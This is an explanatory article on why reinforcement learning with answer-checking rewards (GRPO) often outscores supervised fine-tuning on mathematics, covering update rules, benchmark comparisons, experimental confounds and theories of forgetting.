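# Why reinforcement learning often beats supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, and what each changes inside a language model

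## How the two training methods work

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. A base model already contains a good deal of mathematics but solves problems unreliably, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. RL-trained models often score higher on mathematics than models given SFT on the same problems, but researchers disagree about why.

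### Base models and transformers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a digit. To write a solution, it takes the question as input, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats with the longer text. It stops at a special end token or a length limit. The model can pick greedily, always taking the most probable token, or sample at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. One complete sampled solution is called a rollout.

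Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition problems and used another model to judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template, a fixed wrapper of text, presented the question as a request to an assistant. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers, which would make these "base" models partly fine-tuned before any experiment begins. Most open RL experiments use Qwen models.

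Nearly all current language models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum (leaving out some rescaling):

vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

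An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each token it can attend to. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the head adds a weighted mix of the values to the current token's vector. At the equals sign in "12 + 7 =", for example, a head might bring in information about the two numbers. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to a greater width, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks it back. Barez and colleagues describe MLP blocks as transforming information and often retrieving stored facts. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

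Because the residual stream is a sum of such contributions, researchers can remove or replace one component's contribution and see what changes. They can also study the weights, the matrix entries that training changes, separately from the activations, the vectors that the model computes for each text.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes a problem x and a finished solution with tokens y₁, y₂, … and so on to the last, y_T. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is the negative log-probability of each token, added up over the solution:

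loss = − [ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ]

In supervised fine-tuning, a token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Unexpected tokens therefore cause the largest corrections, whether or not they matter to the mathematics. The model predicts each token from the correct text that precedes it in the given solution, never from its own output.

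People can write the solutions used for SFT, as textbook authors and paid annotators do. A stronger model, called the teacher, can also write them, in which case SFT is called distillation. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B attempt each problem up to 128 times, kept one correct solution per problem if there was one, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting 15,607 pairs.

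The model can also supply its own solutions. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), researchers sample many attempts from the model, keep those with a correct final answer and run ordinary SFT on them. This adds no outside text, but it skews the data towards what the model already does well. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt each of 100 problems 192 times. Only 595 of the 7,961 distinct correct solutions were for the 34 hard problems. RFT usually samples once, at the start. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from DeepSeek, also describes an online version that keeps sampling from the model as it changes during training, which makes the data on-policy.

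Hou and colleagues built one more dataset, which falls between distillation and RFT because its solutions came from a copy of the student model that had already been trained with RL.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Earlier RL for language models used a second network, trained on human preferences, to score each output. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, replaced that network with a program that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, the program usually extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. It does not grade the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

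The most common algorithm in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* introduced it with a learned scoring network instead of a checker. With a checker, one round works as follows.

1. Sample a group of solutions to one problem from the current model. Chaudhry used groups of 8, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Check the final answers. A correct solution gets reward 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
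3. From each reward subtract the group's mean, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that every token in a solution with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a solution with a negative advantage less probable. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated model and new problems.

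Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two upward pushes and the six downward ones add up to zero. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) defines it. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

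Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the general rule. If a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct solution gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight:

| Correct solutions | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
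| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly raises the probability of a rare correct solution to a hard problem and strongly lowers the probability of a rare wrong solution to an easy one. If all eight solutions are correct or all eight are wrong, the problem contributes nothing, so GRPO in effect trains on problems that the model solves some of the time. A model that never samples a correct solution to a problem cannot learn to solve it from this reward.

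GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. It therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution and makes a good opening step in a failed one slightly less likely. Steps that tend to appear in correct solutions become more likely relative to other steps only over many groups.

*DeepSeekMath* writes each method's update as the direction that raises a token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is 1 on every token. For RFT it is 1 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones. For GRPO it is roughly the advantage, which can be negative. GRPO therefore differs from online RFT mainly in the coefficient, and from distillation in both the coefficient and the source of the training text.

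Practical versions add two restraints. The first is clipping, which matters when several updates use the same batch of solutions. A token stops receiving further pushes once its probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a set fraction, which was a fifth in *Tulu 3*. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before RL. KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's. It is the average, over text sampled from the first model, of the logarithm of the first model's probability for that text divided by the second's. Many mathematics experiments drop this penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that it originally kept the model close to the kind of text on which a learned scoring network was accurate, and that an answer checker's accuracy doesn't depend on this closeness.

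Some effects of GRPO can be mistaken for effects of RL in general. The original formula divides each solution's contribution by its length, so a long wrong solution receives a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias accounts for part of the growth in response length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant removes both divisions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the standard deviation, problems with only a few correct answers count for less, though they may be the most instructive.

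### Elicitation or new capability

Pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is the chance that a single sampled solution is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. For example, a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but, if the attempts are independent, a pass@256 of about 92%.

That gap has led to two hypotheses about what RL does. The elicitation hypothesis is that RL makes a model use its existing abilities more often or more reliably. For example, a model that produced the correct solution in 1% of samples before training might produce it in 60% afterwards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k results. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) go further and question whether the RL procedure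 is necessary at all if it only steers a model towards reasoning paths it can already produce. The new-capability hypothesis is that RL enables a model to solve problems that the starting model does not solve within a stated, large number of samples.

A claim about whether a model can solve a problem has to state k, the number of tries allowed. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries, so it is strictly false to say of any solution that the model could never have written it. A large k is also a problem in mathematics because it gives a model many chances to reach a correct integer by bad reasoning.

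Both hypotheses can be partly true. RL might sharpen existing skills on most problems and, on a few, combine familiar steps into solutions that the starting model almost never produced. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds published results on each side and reconciles them by suggesting that RL extends what a model can do when earlier training has supplied the basic skills to combine. The answer may differ for SFT, because a teacher's solutions can contain methods that the student lacked.

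### Four ways a comparison can mislead

An RL-trained model and an SFT-trained one may score differently because they started from different models, rather than because of the training method. *Tulu 3* calls the starting model's abilities "a confounding factor". In its experiments, RL from a weaker and from a stronger version of the same model reached similar rewards on the training problems, but the stronger start usually led to better test results. If one model began as a Qwen and the other as a Llama, the pretraining data alone could explain the gap.

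The training problems may also differ, sometimes by design. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems of two to five arithmetic steps for SFT, then problems of six to nine steps for RL. This design suits a study of how the stages build on each other, but it cannot show that RL is the better method. Even when the problems are the same, the amount of training data can differ. Hou and colleagues point out that RL typically uses eight rollouts per problem, while SFT uses one solution. Matching RL's total took about 138,000 SFT solutions, compared with roughly 15,000 in the usual SFT set.

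Even when SFT and RL use the same base model and problems, a teacher can bring in outside knowledge. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained one base model on one dataset with both methods, but the SFT model copied a teacher's reasoning while the RL model saw only the final answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) did the same with 47,000 problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Any difference between the trained models may therefore reflect both the training method and the source of the solutions. A teacher may help SFT by supplying methods the student lacked, or hurt it by writing in a way that suits the student badly.

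Many RL-trained models had SFT first. Hu and colleagues describe SFT followed by RL as the dominant recipe, and *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a model that had already learned from worked solutions. Comparing such a model with its SFT-only predecessor measures what RL adds to SFT, not which method works better alone. If the final model has an ability that the base model lacks, it may have gained that ability during SFT. *DeReason* (2026) separates these cases by training with SFT only, with RL only, and with SFT then RL. There, the base model's reward climbed steeply over the first 40 steps of RL and then levelled off, while the fine-tuned model started higher and gained little. Researchers who want to isolate RL often apply it directly to a base model, which is called "zero RL".

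Chaudhry's comparison avoids all four problems. GRPO and RFT start from the same base model and use the same problems and checker, with no teacher and no earlier SFT. The comparison covers only synthetic counting exercises and a single 4-billion-parameter model, but most larger studies have fewer controls.

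## Whether RL-trained models do score higher

Researchers compare RL with SFT on mathematics in three ways, with different results. Some train one copy of a base model with SFT and another with RL, and the RL copy often scores higher, usually by a few points. Others apply RL to a model that has already had SFT, which clearly raises its score. A third group compares a model trained with RL alone to one distilled from a far stronger teacher, and the distilled model scores much higher.

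Two tests recur in these studies. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, so one problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) has 30 short-answer problems a year, so one is worth 3.3 points, and luck can produce a gap of 5 or even 10 points.

### The same base model and the same problems

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with both methods. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-14B-Base. Both teams used the same 47,000 problems and the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, and kept only its solutions with a correct final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

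| Base model | Test | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
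| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |

RL scores higher than SFT in all ten rows, but on MATH500 the gain from the base model to SFT is several times larger than the gain from SFT to RL. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RL leads SFT on MATH500 by 8.6 points, or 43 problems, which is too much to put down to chance. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it leads by 2.2 points, or 11 problems. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.9 points if the two scores were independent. It is probably somewhat smaller because both versions were tested on the same problems, but it is still quite possible that they are equally good.

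Shi and colleagues report AIME leads for RL of between one and four problems. They state that they averaged ten runs, but all twelve of their AIME scores are whole numbers of problems out of 30. Averages of ten runs would seldom be whole numbers, so the scores look like single runs. Huan and colleagues also averaged ten runs, and their scores are consistent with that, but their AIME leads are only 3.7 points and 1.0 point. Over half of RL's total lead on their four tests comes from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems on which SFT left the model slightly worse than before training. Huan and colleagues ran OlympiadBench with a different evaluation program and took one greedy answer per problem, so answer format may explain part of that lead.

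The style of the teacher's solutions mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first, and the SFT scores above come from training on solutions with the reasoning. When Huan and colleagues trained the same student on solutions without it, the student scored 16.0 on AIME 2024 instead of 52.0. That 36-point difference is about ten times RL's lead on the same test, so a single SFT result is weak evidence about SFT in general.

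RL also used far more generated text. Huan and colleagues ran RL for 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 1.1 million rollouts in total. SFT used at most 47,000 different solutions, and the model trained on them for one and a half epochs.

A second pair of models gave a mixed result. Another team had already trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on a collection covering mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. Huan and colleagues distilled 232,000 solutions for that collection and fine-tuned the same base model on them. The SFT model scored higher than the RL model on AIME 2024 (35.0 to 24.4) and AIME 2025 (22.6 to 19.2), but lower on MATH500 (78.4 to 83.0). This pair is less closely matched than the first because different teams trained the two models.

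In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of the main pattern. They used RL and SFT to train OLMo-2, an open model from outside the Qwen family, on the same mathematics problems with checkable answers, and kept batch sizes and most other settings the same. RL brought only minor gains on mathematics, and SFT brought larger ones. RL also slightly lowered scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and SFT lowered them further.

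The base model may explain the difference. If OLMo-2 saw fewer worked questions and answers in pretraining than the Qwen models did, RL would have less to reinforce, but the model would still learn just as much from a fixed set of solutions. Testing this would require running the same experiment on several base models with known pretraining data.

A poor fit between teacher and student can't explain every win for RL, since GRPO also beat RFT in Chaudhry's comparison on counting problems, which used no teacher. Before either kind of training, the model solved 67.3% of 300 test problems. Chaudhry trained three versions with each method, using a different selection of problems for each version, and repeated each training run three times. The RFT versions averaged between 65.9% and 69.6%, and the GRPO versions between 74.3% and 78.8%. When both methods trained on the same problems, GRPO led by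 8.4 to 10.9 points. Careless tuning of RFT can't account for the gap, because Chaudhry searched over 27 RFT runs for good settings but used a single borrowed recipe for GRPO.

GRPO's gain also depended on a reward tied to correctness. When Chaudhry rewarded solutions at random, accuracy fell to 47.7%. Rewarding any solution that stated a final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%. Both accuracies were below the untrained model's, though each came from a single run.

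Part of RFT's disadvantage came from using only the untrained model's solutions. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT, each with new samples from the latest model, RFT closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry also cites Xiong and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues, who found that filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when they resampled at every iteration. The experiment therefore shows GRPO beating one low-compute form of RFT, and its lead might shrink considerably against a form that resamples throughout training.

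### Tests outside mathematics

RL's advantage is larger and more consistent on material not covered in training. Huan and colleagues gave their models four tests that need little reasoning, covering conversation, common sense about time, instruction following and detecting false statements. The base model averaged 45.7, the RL model 53.2 and the SFT model 21.1. On instruction following, the base model scored 69.2, the RL model 70.0 and the SFT model 42.3.

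On four other reasoning tests, SFT raised the average score from 30.2 to 45.3 and RL raised it to 51.0. (The paper prints RL's average as 60.0, which does not match the four RL scores.) SFT did slightly better than RL on planning, with 68.6 against 65.4. On coding, RL raised the model's score from 29.7 to 40.6, while SFT lowered it to 21.9.

Shi and colleagues saw a similar split on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 before training, 76.1 after RL and 30.1 after SFT. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 20.1, about what guessing among five options would give, and rose to 50.5 after RL. Mathematics problems teach hardly any everyday facts, so RL probably taught this model to give answers in a form the test could score. Similarly, a model trained with SFT to write long solutions may do badly on a test that expects short answers without having lost the underlying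 knowledge.

RL does not always protect other abilities. Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 released models, using an index that divides a model's relative change on other tests by its relative change on mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RL, scored −6.8, nearly the same as the −6.7 of LIMO-32B, which was trained with SFT.

### RL after SFT

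*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured what RL added to fine-tuned models that can run code while they solve a problem. The models were first fine-tuned on about 300,000 solutions written by the large model DeepSeek-R1-0528, after another DeepSeek model had replaced some of the calculations with short programs. They were then trained with GRPO on 42,000 harder problems. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

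| Model | AIME 2024, SFT only | AIME 2024, SFT then RL | AIME 2025, SFT only | AIME 2025, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.5 | 59.6 | 34.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 89.8 | 72.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.9 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 86.4 |

RL added between 5.9 and 15.1 points. The largest model gained the fewest points, but it had the least room to improve. On AIME 2024, RL removed about 42% of the largest model's remaining errors, compared with 27% of the smallest model's.

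The change of training method may not account for all of these gains. The RL stage used new problems, chosen because the 8-billion-parameter SFT model did not solve them on all eight attempts. It also raised the limit on response length in steps from 48,000 to 96,000 tokens, while SFT had used texts of at most 32,000. The reward included a bonus for running code in correct solutions, and the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions that used code rose from 70% to 95%. A further round of SFT on the new problems might have produced part of the improvement.

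More SFT data can raise scores as much as RL does. Luo and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only 20,000 solutions, and it scored 60.5 on AIME 2024. RL raised that to 76.2. SFT on 300,000 solutions reached 78.4 without RL. The best model in the AgentMath family, with 235 billion parameters, had only SFT because RL at that size cost too much. It scored 93.4 on AIME 2024 and 90.8 on AIME 2025.

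Luo and colleagues also collected other teams' published scores, which show gains from RL after distillation too. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.9 on AIME 2024 and 59.0 on AIME 2025. Further RL on that model produced Skywork-OR1-32B, which scored 82.2 and 73.3 on the same tests. RL on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model produced DeepScaleR and raised the AIME 2024 score from 28.8 to 40.0.

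### RL against distillation from a much stronger teacher

The same collection contains models that different teams built from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Two were trained only with RL, and two were trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, or its May 2025 update, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

| Model built from Qwen2.5-32B | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 48.1 | 36.0 |
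| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 50.0 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.9 | 59.0 |
| AM-DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distill-32B | Distillation from R1-0528 | 87.1 | – |

The first distilled model leads the better RL-only model by about 23 points on each test. The teams used different problems and amounts of compute, so the comparison is not controlled, but the gap is far larger than those between SFT and RL in the matched studies. The gap is similar for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 after distillation from R1 and 33.3 after RL alone (SimpleRL-Zero-7B).

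The student's score rises with the teacher's. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8 and R1-0528 scored 91.4. The student distilled from R1-0528 scored 87.1, which also beats Skywork-OR1-32B, a model distilled from R1 and then trained with RL. Better solutions from the teacher improved the 32-billion-parameter model more than an added RL stage did.

Distillation from R1 also depends on RL, so its success doesn't show that imitation is better than RL. DeepSeek trained R1 with RL, and the smaller model benefits from that training by learning from R1's solutions. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so a laboratory training the strongest model available must find better solutions some other way.

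SFT on such solutions needs surprisingly little data at first. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 solutions in R1's style from a single area of mathematics, and its accuracy was within about four points of 55% whichever area was used. Accuracy then grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of solutions, so each doubling of the data added a similar number of points.

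### Conditions that favour RL

RL does best when the starting model can solve the training problems but rarely does. Chaudhry sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. On the easy ones, with at least six successes, the starting model already scored 92.0%, and every RFT and GRPO version scored between 92% and 97%. On the hard ones, with at most one success, the starting model's greedy answers were right 29.0% of the time. RFT versions scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO versions between 40.7% and 58.0%. Nearly all of GRPO's lead over RFT came from problems outside the easy group.

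RL stalls when the starting model almost never succeeds. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) gives an example from programming languages with little training data, where most of the base model's programs contained syntax errors and earned nearly the same low reward. After SFT, the model wrote programs that ran, and some passed more tests than others, so GRPO could then improve the model. The same could happen in mathematics when the base model is weak or the problems are very hard.

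RL's advantage over SFT depends on the quality of the solutions used for SFT. GRPO led by about ten points when SFT used solutions sampled once from the untrained model. Its lead was usually smaller when the solutions came from Qwen3-32B, and it fell far behind SFT when they came from DeepSeek-R1. These results come from different tasks and models, so the sizes of the gaps are not strictly comparable, but their order makes sense because RL has to discover good solutions by sampling, while a strong teacher supplies them from the start.

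The kind of answer a task requires may also matter. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares the methods on requests to software tools, where an answer counts only if it reproduces all the reference calls. Across six sizes of Qwen3 model, when models were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, SFT did best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in two, and SFT followed by GRPO in one. On other datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average advantage over SFT was less than one point. In this task the reference text is the whole correct answer, so SFT trains the model on exactly what the test checks. A mathematics problem has one final answer but many sound ways to reach it, and much of SFT's training goes into matching the wording of one of them.

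## What theory predicts about the two methods

Some of these results follow from the update rules. GRPO compares correct solutions with wrong ones and trains on text the model has just written, while ordinary SFT does neither. Researchers have worked out what each difference should do, though their proofs cover much simpler models than the ones people use.

### Learning from wrong solutions

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so a single solution can't show which of its steps helped. A group of solutions gives some indication. Suppose the model samples G solutions to a problem and n are correct. A certain pattern, such as a faulty shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the correct solutions and k⁻ of the wrong ones. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe derive the total push on that pattern. Each correct solution has an advantage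 of √((G − n)/n) and each wrong one −√(n/(G − n)), which are the earlier formulas with p = n/G. Adding up the advantages of all solutions that contain the pattern gives

k⁺ × √((G − n)/n) − k⁻ × √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × [ k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) ]

The square root on the right is positive whenever the group contains both correct and wrong solutions, so the bracket determines the direction. The bracket is the share of correct solutions that have the pattern minus the share of wrong solutions that have it. The derivation leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and differences in solution length.

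If four of the eight solutions in a group are correct, and the pattern appears in two of the correct ones and three of the wrong ones, the bracket is 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the pattern less likely. RFT discards the wrong solutions and trains the model to copy the pattern, because half of the correct solutions contain it.

RFT is more sensitive to failures than this example suggests. The model used the pattern in five of its eight solutions, or 62.5%. Fitting the four correct solutions pulls that rate towards 50%, so RFT also makes the pattern rarer. In general, the pattern's share of the correct solutions minus its share of all solutions equals (1 − n/G) times the same bracket, so this difference always has the same sign as the bracket. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove more broadly that, with unlimited samples from the current model and very small updates, RFT changes the weights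 in the same direction as basic RL.

The methods differ when samples are few and updates are larger. RFT then trains the model to copy everything in a handful of accepted solutions, including harmless errors, with no failed solutions to offset them. Abdulsalam and colleagues say this is why RFT produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO in their experiment with an artificial grammar. If the RFT data also stays fixed, the pattern in the example settles at around 50%, whereas GRPO keeps reducing it as long as the pattern is more common in wrong solutions.

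GRPO has little to compare when a model makes the same mistake in every sample. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested GRPO after SFT on synthetic exercises in diagnosing hardware and training faults. In a pilot, SFT had nearly solved the exercises. Sixty steps of GRPO then added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of exercise, which is within the margin of error, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were identical across samples, which probably left GRPO with a weak signal.

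### Staying close to the starting model

Most problems have several good solutions, and two equally accurate models can use them in different proportions. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of samples, by method B in 9.99% and by method C in 0.01%, and fails in the other 60%. The perfectly accurate model closest to it never fails and uses the three methods in the same ratio as before, so A rises to 75%, B to about 25% and C to 0.025%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9. SFT on a textbook that always uses method C produces an equally accurate model with a divergence of ln(1/0.0001), or about 9.2.

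Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL tends towards the closest accurate model even without a KL penalty. At each step, RL reweights solutions that the model already writes, so nothing in the training favours C over A. The paper proves that RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest perfectly accurate model if the possible models form an exponential family that includes a perfectly accurate one, and if each round of training fits the reweighted solutions almost exactly.

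Real training does not meet the theorem's conditions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack the required form. GRPO also takes small steps instead of fitting each round's solutions fully, and no model becomes perfectly accurate on hard mathematics. The theorem explains a tendency, so it does not guarantee the result in practice.

Their experiments show that tendency. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and measured how much other abilities declined. With RL, scores on other tests hardly changed as the model improved on the new task. With SFT, those scores fell as the model improved, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions used for SFT, so that comparison changed the source of the solutions as well as the training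 method.

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different labelings were equally accurate. They could calculate which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels preserved earlier abilities better than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained classifier did about as well as RL. In this setting, the choice of training data accounted for RL's advantage. Nobody can do the same calculation for a language model, so the cleanest version of this test has been possible only with the small classifier.

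KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across the classifier runs and 71% across the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker relationship across its own language models, with a correlation of 0.52.

How close a model stays to the original mainly predicts how much of its earlier ability it keeps, and is a weaker predictor of how well it does on the task it was trained for. This fits the earlier comparisons, where RL's lead over SFT was larger and more consistent outside mathematics than in it.

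### Whether the data or the objective matters more

RL differs from SFT in where its solutions come from and how it weights them. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that combine these two factors differently, using the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that copies only correct solutions were on-policy, meaning they sampled solutions from the current model. SFT and SimPO, which learns from pairs of correct and wrong answers, used fixed data from other models. The two on-policy methods behaved alike and forgot little. SimPO forgot roughly as much as SFT, even though it learned from wrong answers as GRPO does. On-policy data, rather than the use of wrong answers, therefore appears to prevent forgetting.

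Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about forgetting, but their results show that the objective greatly affects learning. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE, an older RL method that does not compare solutions within a group. The SFT solutions came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

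| Starting model | Method | Gain on Countdown | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| | REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| | REINFORCE | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| | GRPO | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both RL methods used on-policy data and neither caused forgetting, but GRPO's gains were eight times as large as REINFORCE's with Llama and more than twice as large with Qwen. Comparing solutions within a group seems to speed up learning considerably. Every method ran for two epochs, so REINFORCE might have caught up with longer training. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely affected forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

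In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on a model's own correct solutions caused much more forgetting than the theory predicts. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on its own correct Countdown solutions lost 25.3 points on other tasks, about the same as with a teacher's solutions, while GRPO caused no loss. The theory predicts little forgetting because the starting model's correct solutions are samples from the closest perfectly accurate model. But it assumes that training fits the full range of solutions the model might write. Here the model was trained twice on at most five solutions per problem, so it could learn their exact wording. SFT also keeps updating the model on problems it has already mastered, whereas GRPO stops once every solution in a group is correct.

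When Chen and colleagues drew new solutions from the model at the start of each epoch, SFT was at least as accurate as SFT on the teacher's solutions and caused little or no forgetting. They tested this on instruction following and general knowledge, not on arithmetic. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in training a model to reason more briefly. SFT on continually resampled solutions shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy, while the same objective on a fixed set of solutions shortened it only modestly and accuracy fell substantially.

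Hou and colleagues found that SFT could match RL on mathematics when given better data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on solutions from a copy of the model already trained with RL. With one solution per problem, SFT averaged 51.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 50.9% for RL and 42.7% before training. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B did about as well, averaging 50.3%.

Outside mathematics, SFT scored lower than RL with both sources of solutions, but the difference was smaller with solutions from the RL-trained copy. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, RL scored 45.7%, SFT on the copy's solutions 19.4% and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would score far higher than 1.1%, so much of this gap probably comes from answers that the test program could not parse.

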